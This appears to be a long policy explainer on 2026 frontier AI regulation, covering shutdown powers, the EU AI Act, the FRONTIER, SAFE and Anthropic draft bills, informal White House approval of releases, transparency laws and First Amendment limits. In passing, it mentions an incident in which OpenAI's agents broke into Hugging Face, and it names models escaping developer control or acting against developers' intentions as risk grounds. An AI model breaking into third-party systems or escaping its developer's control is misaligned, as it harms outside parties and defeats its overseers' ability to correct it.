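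On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, one of several bills described in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Like SB 1047, it would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. But stop power also requires someone outside the company to have the authority to order a shutdown.

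California may now seek that authority. On 18 November 2026, the state published a report commissioned by Governor Newsom that calls for emergency shutdown orders if catastrophe is imminent and for the power to "cap" recursive self-improvement (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. An emergency order would be quicker than the lawsuit SB 1047 relied on, but the proposal was not yet a bill.

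### The European Union: reducing the risk as well as reporting it

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation covering many kinds of AI, has imposed duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has such risk. A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will, but it may argue that its model is an exception.

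Developers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The requirement to mitigate risks takes the act beyond transparency. A company whose framework promised very little could describe a danger accurately, do almost nothing about it and still comply with SB 53, but it would be breaking the law in the EU.

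The act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, that gives companies a way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must show by other means that they meet them.

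Under the safety chapter, a company works through four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks of its model. These always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
2. It defines levels of risk, largely in terms of the model's capabilities, and decides which levels are acceptable.
3. It tests the model and compares the results with those levels, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
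4. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

With a safety margin of six points, the fictional biology model that scored 60% against a threshold of 65% would have counted as crossing it, and the company would have had to act. But the company chooses both the threshold and the margin. The Code's main protection against a convenient choice is a detailed report to the Commission's AI Office, in which the company justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators in most cases.

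The Code is also stricter than the state laws about reporting incidents. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as the theft of its weights, within five days. California requires a report of such a theft only if someone is hurt as a result.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they don't provide enough information, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the company to comply with the act, to reduce a serious risk found in the evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before imposing any of these requirements, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any commitments the company offers there binding. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,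 whichever is higher, so a company with $2 billion in revenue could be fined up to $60 million.

The Commission doesn't need to show that a disaster is imminent or get a judge's permission, although the company can challenge its decisions in the EU courts. In this respect, its powers are broader than those in any of the American proposals with an emergency test. But restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the European market, so the Commission seems to have no comparable power over a model that an American company is still training or uses only in the United States.

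A company may release a model in the EU without asking for approval, but it must be able to defend the decision to an authority that can reverse it. Reversal works reasonably well for a model that runs on the company's own servers. If the company has published the weights, a recall can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides first

In autumn 2026, Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft federal bill. Covered companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Most of this resembles SB 53, but the bill adds regular reviews by registered outside evaluators and a narrow power to stop a model.

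Under the bill's stop power, an evaluator who finds an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report the risk to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The judge could do so only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that no other federal body could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model.

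Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed so far has caused widespread deaths or comparable damage. The power could still be used, because the legal test concerns the harm a model might do, but the government would have to convince a judge that an unprecedented harm was both likely enough and imminent. The water utility test would probably not be enough. It showed that novices could break into one laboratory copy with the model's help, but the government would still need evidence that somebody was about to attempt a real attack on a scale that could hurt dozens of people.

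Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He preferred the draft's rules on auditors' access to information to FRONTIER's. He thought its main weaknesses were that it gave officials almost no power to make detailed rules and less power to shut a model down. He added that limiting these powers might make sense even to someone who takes safety seriously, if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. His fuller comments appear in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi).

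Anthropic has had reason for such distrust, since the Pentagon banned the company in February 2026 and the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. thezvi reads the draft less kindly, as a sign that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so critics could fairly ask what the public would get in return.

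Both readings fit the text. Requiring a judge protects a reckless company as well as one facing an official with a grudge. The high threshold is a bigger obstacle than the delay, which may matter less than it seems because federal judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours.

### The FRONTIER Act: an official acts and a court reviews

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Its duties would grow with the size of the company, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). All frontier developers would publish transparency reports. Large ones would also publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and undergo an annual compliance audit, much as in Illinois. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion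 in AI development spending over three years would count as "very large" and would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

The verifier's job is harder than a compliance auditor's. It must assess whether the company's safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable, which the bill defines as outweighed by the model's expected benefits. In the earlier calculation, the same comparison made a release worthwhile only if the chance of danger was below 2%. Nobody knows how to measure that probability to within a few percentage points, so a verifier would have plenty of room to reach the answer its client wanted. The bill tries to limit this by letting the government oversee verifiers and having Congress's audit office report every year on whether they are independent of the industry.

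In June, an aide to Trahan told Transformer (*The best AI bill yet may not get far*) that if the verifier found a company's safeguards inadequate, the bill would force the company to do whatever the verifier considered necessary. That would have given a private body something close to a regulator's power. The July summary mentions no such duty. Under the summary, a verifier must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but only if it finds an "imminent catastrophic risk".

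The secretary could then restrict or suspend a model's development, release or internal use. There are two kinds of order:

- A **provisional order** needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close for that.
- A **final order** needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.

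Together, the orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding. Each order must state what the company has to do to have it lifted. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. Ignoring an order could cost the company $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million over the full term of a provisional order. Wilful violations would be crimes.

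Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the government wins in court, while FRONTIER allows it to be taken off the market before the company gets a hearing. FRONTIER's approach prevents harm in the meantime if the government is right, but the company loses sales it may never recover if the government is wrong.

The grounds for an order also look easier to meet. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass harm. An official could therefore argue that a model creating such a risk today qualifies, even if no attack is close, though a court might insist on a more immediate danger. The definition also covers help that a model gives to people building cyber weapons, so the hacking ability in the water utility test would at least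 be relevant.

Trahan has since revised the bill. She released a summary of the new version on 19 November 2026 (Targeted News Service), but the full text was still unpublished on 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, whereas the new one would let stricter state laws remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the new bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

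Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. The time limits and court procedure described above come from the July version, and the final text may change them.

### The SAFE AI Act: government testers inside the company

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to licensing without requiring a licence. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had released it as a discussion draft by 4 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main federal proposals (the others are FRONTIER and MONITOR) and the only one with bipartisan support.

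The government would place its own evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organisations for this testing. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

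The company in the water utility example would meet the evaluators in February, before its engineers started using the model, rather than just before its launch in April. The evaluators could repeat the test with more novices or a more realistic copy of the control system. If the model fell short of the standard, the government would not need to prove that an attack was imminent.

A licensing authority can stop a release by doing nothing, whereas in the published account of SAFE the secretary has to act to block one. That difference would disappear if the evaluators could take as long as they liked, because a company that can't launch until they finish is in effect waiting for permission. A deadline after which the company may launch would preserve the difference.

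SAFE would also regulate the speed of AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their frontier models improve or on the resources they put into building them, such as a cap on the share of computing power that goes to research. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A licence for a single model can't easily limit the speed of development, since each model in a series might pass its own test while the series as a whole advanced faster than anyone could check.

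The bill's biggest weakness is that most of it wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would have until September 2028 to comply. Only the secretary's emergency power to halt models would start almost immediately.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill that would combine a duty of care with government power to block certain unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' account of the draft. Companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, a duty similar to the "reasonable care" in SB 1047. They could challenge the government's blocking decisions in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about how much power the government should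 have and who should run the tests.

### When a voluntary scheme works like a licence

None of these federal bills is law. The Trump administration has still stopped or delayed releases, even though Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 makes early government access voluntary and prohibits a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, Anthropic halted access to two models because of restrictions under US export controls, the rules on which technologies may go to foreigners. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and the models became available again the next day. These controls were compulsory, and their legal force didn't come from the executive order.

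In late June, the White House also told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, according to press reports collected in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had reportedly made the decision because of the model's hacking ability. In a memo to staff, Altman reportedly wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. He also told the government that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

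Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a programme that gave selected partners early access to models with strong hacking skills. The companies had chosen the partners themselves, but in July the government's role appeared to grow. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report that the partner lists now needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

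Altman's memo is the stronger evidence because it describes an approval process from the company's side, although the public knows the memo only through the press. The CNBC report is harder to assess, because the White House's answer might be legally accurate even if everything CNBC reported is true. A company can agree voluntarily because it fears the consequences of refusing.

A rough calculation illustrates this. Suppose the government asks a company to delay a model by 14 days. If the company refuses, it may suffer a suspension like Anthropic's, which lasted 19 days. Suppose also that a day of suspension costs three times as much as a day of delay, because customers already depend on the model. If q is the probability of suspension, the company does better to wait whenever

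q × 19 × 3 > 14

which means a q above about 25%. The cost ratio is invented, but a company that had just watched the government suspend its rival's models could easily put the probability that high. The government would then get its delay without ever having to give an order.

By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. The administration had shared a draft of its standards with the AI companies in late July but still had not published the framework. Conner notes that this left unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

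OpenAI did not legally need a licence to release GPT-5.6, because no statute made it illegal to do so without approval. In practice, a government office decided which customers could have the model and when, as a licensing authority would. That practical control seems more important here than the legal position, at least for the weeks that Altman's memo covers. It is less clear that every later release needed the same permission.

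The informal system lacks most of the protections that usually come with a licence. A company can't prepare for a test that has no published standard, and if the refusal is an informal request, there may be no decision to challenge in court. Outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. Hashim found the lack of standards frustrating but thought it good that the government was acting at all. Trahan was harsher, calling existing federal governance of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" and offering her bill as the alternative (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

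A statute that lets the government stop models could leave it with less freedom to do so than it has taken for itself. Under FRONTIER's July text, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency orders the text creates. Anthropic's draft goes further. It bars every federal body except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and it requires the department to go to court. FRONTIER's clause might not have prevented the June suspension, since officials could have cited a different ground, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

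According to Lau and colleagues, Bloomberg reported in July that the administration might also set up a more formal body, an independent regulator that would check AI models with industry input. The proposal was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. Brokers can't opt out of FINRA's rules, so if the new regulator copied FINRA closely, its rules would be compulsory too, even though the industry helped to run it.

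### The White House Accord and its audit deadline

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. *United States*, the lawyer Tam's survey of American frontier AI rules, notes that the accord is voluntary, like the government's framework for testing models' cyber abilities. The accord also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

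At its first meeting, in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also put an official, Emil Michael, in charge of setting up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. By early December, the government had given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

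That deadline falls a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. Illinois will require the audit by law, but companies have only promised to meet the White House deadline, so ignoring it would not be illegal. However, if a large developer falsely claimed that an outside auditor was checking how it manages catastrophic risk, California's attorney general could sue under SB 53's ban on false statements.

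## Why is transparency called the least intrusive safety rule, and is it?

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, and making it illegal to lie about complying with the framework. The company wanted the rule to be "lightweight and flexible", and Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) likewise called transparency a "light-touch" approach. Anthropic later drafted a bill that went much further and would let a federal judge suspend a model.

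People who disagree about stronger rules have agreed on transparency measures. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, held opposing views on SB 1047. Less than three weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, they proposed four transparency measures in a joint essay. They described the measures as "lower-downside" than other regulation and more likely to win wide support. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) reproduces the essay.

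"Least intrusive" can mean that a rule takes the fewest decisions away from companies, costs them the least, requires the least knowledge from the state or is the easiest to undo. Transparency does well on most of these counts, with exceptions. Voluntary promises and ordinary liability law are milder, since they require no paperwork in advance, so the claim makes more sense as a comparison with other rules that bind companies before anyone gets hurt.

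### What a company keeps and what it gives up

Under a transparency requirement, the company still decides whether to release its model. Ball and Kokotajlo would preserve this freedom even when requiring safety cases, in which developers argue that their models won't cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to publish these arguments, with redactions, so that scientists could criticise them, but no regulator would approve or reject them.

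A rough calculation shows why companies value being able to release a model without waiting for approval. Suppose a new model would add $500 million a year to a company's revenue. Each day of delay would cost about $1.4 million in sales, so a four-week licence review would cost about $38 million even if the authority approved the model. Ten employees writing safety reports full-time might cost $4 million a year, about as much as three days of delay. These figures are invented, but most companies in this position would much rather write the reports.

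Transparency rules still take some freedom from companies. SB 53 makes a company follow its own framework, so it can no longer drop a promise without saying so. Anthropic's proposal would also make each company name an officer responsible for the framework and confirm, before deploying a frontier model, that it has put the framework into practice. An officer who doubted this could delay the release, even though no regulator would have the power to stop it.

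A transparency rule also takes away a company's choice to stay silent, which a licensing system with confidential applications might preserve. Ball and Kokotajlo want the public to learn when a developer first observes a major new capability, but not how it was achieved. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Rivals would still learn that the capability was achievable, which may itself be valuable.

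### What the state does not need to know

A legislature has to know that a precaution works before prescribing it. California's building code limits the height of a step to 7.5 inches, as Bommasani and colleagues note in their June 2025 report for Governor Newsom. Regulators arrived at such numbers through long trial and error. Nobody yet knows how many hours an AI model's biology filter must withstand attack. A transparency law can let the company decide and require it to publish its answer.

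This also means the law goes out of date more slowly. Anthropic argued that rigid standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench supports this point. Because the law named no test, OpenAI could build a harder one. A statute that named ExploitBench would have required OpenAI to keep running it, even though it could no longer distinguish Astra from a stronger model.

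But the state still has to know which dangers to ask about. Anthropic's proposal required frameworks to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from models acting autonomously against their developers' intentions. It did not list cyberattacks by human users. Fourteen months later, hacking became the first capability that OpenAI rated Critical. Companies could have covered hacking voluntarily, but a law with only that minimum list would not have required it. SB 53 lists cyberattacks but seems to leave out those that a human directs.

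The state also needs technical knowledge if it wants to compare the reports. OpenAI asked for comparable transparency reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint lists obligations that have to be met in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. The objection seems right, because two companies' scores on a biology test are comparable only if somebody has settled how to run it. A government can pass a transparency law before it has settled this, but it will have to do so later if it wants to know which company's model is more dangerous.

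The rule that determines which companies the law covers may age faster than the duties themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use OpenAI's o1-mini as an example. This small model outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Counting operations also raises awkward questions:

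- If a training run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, does the repeated work count?
- Does the computing power that another model used to generate training data count?
- If a model keeps learning after release, is all its ordinary use part of its training?

A legislature can answer these questions, but the answers may soon be outdated and may differ between states. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate companies instead of individual models. Their example is a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The companies at the frontier change less often than their models do. A covered company could report at regular intervals on everything it trains, stores or runs, so officials would not have to decide whether a modified model counts as new.

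SB 53 mixes the two approaches by using both compute and revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such mixtures a possible intermediate step, although a law that uses a compute threshold still has some of the threshold's problems.

### A rule for a handful of companies

A transparency law can exempt nearly every company. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier AI. Anthropic suggested a cutoff of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. California set the cutoff for its heavier duties at $500 million in revenue. These cutoffs spare small companies and let the few officials who understand AI concentrate on the firms that matter most.

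This argument shows only that the rule covers few companies, not that it is mild for those companies. A licensing law could use the same limits, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its most demanding duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. Transparency's real advantage is that mistakes about which companies to cover do less harm. A harmless company covered by mistake has to publish some documents, whereas under a licensing law it would have to wait for permission to sell its product.

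The line can also leave out dangerous companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a law covering only the largest developers may be inadequate once models well behind the frontier can help people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but call them "wholly incomplete" because they leave out market concentration, surveillance and other harms from the technology industry.

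### Evidence for later rules

Governments have to make AI policy with little evidence. If they act early, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Bommasani and colleagues recommend rules that produce evidence in the meantime, including public disclosure, independent testing and incident reporting. Under their approach, which they call "trust but verify", policymakers should draw on developers' expertise because developers know their own models best, but others must be able to check developers' claims.

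Better evidence could lead to stronger rules or weaker ones. Ball and Kokotajlo warn that a poorly informed public might pass "clueless" laws that do harm, or pass none when they are needed. Anthropic also presented its framework as a way for policymakers to find out whether further regulation is warranted. This explains much of transparency's appeal, since people who want stronger rules and people who want weaker ones can support the same law if they expect the evidence to prove them right.

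However, the evidence may accumulate slowly. Suppose that critical safety incidents happen independently, and that companies detect and report all of them. If the industry averages λ incidents a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−λ), which is about 5% for an average of three and 37% for an average of one. A first year without reports would therefore be strong evidence against an average of three incidents a year, but only weak evidence against an average of one. Legislators would still know very little about how often to expect a catastrophe.

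Companies may also search less thoroughly for dangers if they expect the results to lead to stronger rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this problem for laws that apply only to models with proven dangerous properties, because a developer could avoid such a law by not investigating. A transparency law that applies regardless of test results weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, since alarming reports from several companies could still lead Congress to regulate them all.

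### Starting with the mildest tool

The best-known theory of when to move to stronger rules comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, officials persuade companies to comply, and most cases should end there. If a company won't cooperate, officials send a warning, then seek civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspend or revoke its licence. If the company reforms, officials move back down the pyramid.

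Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion works because regulators can escalate to harsher penalties. A company is more likely to listen to a polite official who could close it down. Starting with persuasion also saves money and preserves the goodwill of companies that would have complied anyway.

A government can begin by letting an industry regulate itself and move towards direct commands if that fails. One step in between is "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, the state approves them, and breaking them is illegal. SB 53 is similar, but nobody approves the companies' rules and the harshest penalty is a fine.

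American AI policy has nevertheless escalated roughly as the theory suggests. California began with transparency, Illinois added audits, and the November 2026 report for Newsom proposed shutdown orders. Anthropic's proposals moved in the same direction. Events probably influenced these changes more than the reports filed under SB 53 did, but legislators could build on duties companies already had.

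Legislatures are slow to move from mild rules to stronger ones. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it might be Critical. A government that waits for such an announcement before creating stronger powers will be too late for that model. Bommasani and colleagues draw a related warning from the early internet, which was designed for a small, trusted community. In 1988, a student's experimental program spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of connected machines within a day, yet the weaknesses persisted as the network became commercial. Mild early rules may also become hard to strengthen once companies have built their business around them.

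Winter and Bullock would address this by preparing the stronger tools in advance. They want governments to hire experts, build secure channels for information and adopt legal definitions that officials can update quickly. In their view, this would impose only "negligible" burdens on AI companies, and taxpayers would bear most of the cost. A legislature could also back a transparency rule from the start with emergency powers that stay unused until a court or agency finds a specified danger. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create such powers.

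If a transparency requirement proves useless, a government can usually repeal it more easily than it can close a licensing agency. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty with one signature. Airline regulation took years to end. From 1938, the federal government decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Congress voted to end this system in 1978, but the Civil Aeronautics Board, which ran it, didn't close until 1985. Established airlines had grown used to protection from new competitors, and AI companies with licences could come to want the same protection.

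A statute lasts longer than an executive order like Biden's, which is part of its purpose. Anthropic wanted a law so that companies could not later stop making the disclosures they were making voluntarily. Publication also can't be undone by repeal, since attackers who have learned a dangerous detail will still know it after the duty to publish it ends.

### What compliance costs

There are few official estimates of the cost. The most relevant is from the Commerce Department, which estimated that its abandoned 2024 rule would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that would cost $1 million a year, or about $67,000 for each of 15 companies. That is about 0.013% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales.

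SB 53 requires more than answering a questionnaire, but even if compliance cost a hundred times as much as answering one, it would take only 1.3% of revenue from the smallest company subject to the law's heavier duties. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that companies already produce much of the information for internal use, and that governments can reduce the cost by designing good reporting systems and avoiding duplicate requests. Their argument is more convincing for a company that already tests its models thoroughly than for one that would have to build a testing team before it had anything useful to report.

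Specialists' time may be the scarcest resource, because a company can't hire virologists who understand AI as quickly as it can hire writers. The people who can explain a biology test are often the ones who run it and repair the safeguards afterwards. If they spend the week before a release on paperwork, they may have less time to fix the filters.

Outside audits raise a different problem, because a shortage of auditors could delay new models. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a piece in the opinion newsletter amuse, compares the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers to bridge inspectors. If only three firms could inspect bridges and every appointment took nine months, the shortage would work like a ban on new bridges. The comparison holds only where a company must wait for an audit before releasing a model. Illinois doesn't require that, so a shortage of auditors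 there would lead to missed audit deadlines rather than delayed releases.

### State laws and federal preemption

Companies also object to complying with several governments' rules at once. A large developer covered by the California, New York and Illinois acts may have to send each state four summaries of internal use a year, 12 in total. The extra work is modest so far, because the company can probably reuse most of the text. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes all three acts as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

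The burden would grow if more states passed such laws and the laws diverged. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states and countries still disagree about key definitions and whom to cover. New York can already add reporting duties by regulation. A company might then have to follow different definitions of an incident in New York and California while still investigating what had happened.

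A federal law could replace these duties with a single set, but people disagree about whether states should be allowed to demand more than the federal standard (a floor) or not (a ceiling). Companies generally gain more from a ceiling, since under a floor they still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

Congress has argued about this since before SB 53 became law. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directing the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. A president can't override state laws alone. Congress must do it, or an agency must act under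 a power Congress has given it.

Supporters of a ceiling argue that a company should not need 50 legal opinions to sell one product, as the newsletter amuse puts it, though amuse adds that national rules must also reduce the total burden. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants preemption to be narrow and conditional. Its paper *The path for federal frontier AI governance* would let a federal law displace state rules only if it met minimum conditions, and only in the specific area Congress had chosen to regulate. The revised FRONTIER Act, which lets stricter state laws stand, has moved in this direction.

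A federal transparency law that barred states from requiring anything stronger would be hard to describe as a mild first step, and the public could lose more from it than companies would gain. Copying the three state acts into federal law would save companies some duplicate filings. But the bar on stronger state rules could end Illinois's audits before anyone had seen an audit report, and no state could try a stronger version until Congress changed the law.

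### Does reporting lead to control?

Some critics fear that a government that starts by asking for information will end up deciding which models companies may release. Events in June 2026 made this fear more credible. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, described Trump's voluntary testing programme as licensing in all but name, as did a commentator in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

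The government restricted Anthropic's models through export controls, not a transparency requirement, and could have done so even if Anthropic had never reported anything. According to the Cato Institute, officials justified the restriction with verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. Written reports might have made that harder. If officials must base a restriction on a document, the company can point out errors in it and a judge can read it.

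Companies have good reason to demand transparency from the government as well. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants limits on officials who restrict a model, including mandatory disclosures and access to the courts. In October, the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticized the lack of a published threshold for when a company had broken its agreements with the White House. It also quoted an official's warning that the government would likely use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate".

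Still, supporters of transparency can't promise that reporting will never lead to control. They recommend it partly because it produces evidence for later rules, and some of that evidence may justify a licence or a ban. They can promise only that legislators would have to vote openly for the stronger rule. That promise has some value if the statute sets clear limits, but much less if officials can use the reports to pressure companies privately.

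### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. A transparency requirement forces a company to speak, so in this respect it may be more intrusive than a rule that only restricts what the company sells.

The starting point is the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Governments can pass this test fairly easily, and lower courts have extended it to other purposes, such as health and safety.

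In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court showed the limits of that test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that the centres were likely to win their challenge because the notice concerned the state's services rather than their own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. The Court also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed centres as unduly burdensome.

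*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a closer comparison for AI transparency rules. A California law made large social media companies report to the attorney general how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. The attorney general had to publish the reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. Although the law was called a transparency measure, it made companies take positions on contested political questions. The state later agreed not to enforce those provisions.

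The first major legal test for AI disclosure concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including their sources, their approximate size and whether they contain copyrighted material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that the law probably compels only commercial speech, since it gives people information they can use to choose between models.

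The ruling is a limited victory for the state. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* stresses that Bernal found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not declare the law constitutional. He left room for a better-supported trade secret claim. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

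Even if xAI loses the appeal, the decision may not settle whether SB 53 is constitutional. The size of a dataset is a fact, whereas a catastrophic-risk assessment also contains judgements. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold factual disclosures than "highly subjective" ones. A duty to publish that a model answered 90 of 150 biology questions correctly should be fairly safe in court. A duty to explain why 65% is an acceptable threshold is more vulnerable, although readers may need that explanation more than the score.

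Bernal's reasoning also applies less well to dangerous capabilities. He emphasised that the disclosures help people decide whether to use a model, but a report on biological weapons matters just as much to people who will never use the model. California could answer that the report still describes the company's own product, and that SB 53 lets the company use its own words. The second answer is weaker after *X Corp.*, where companies also chose their own words. California would mainly have to persuade a court that whether a model can help make a weapon is a technical question, unlike what counts as hate speech.

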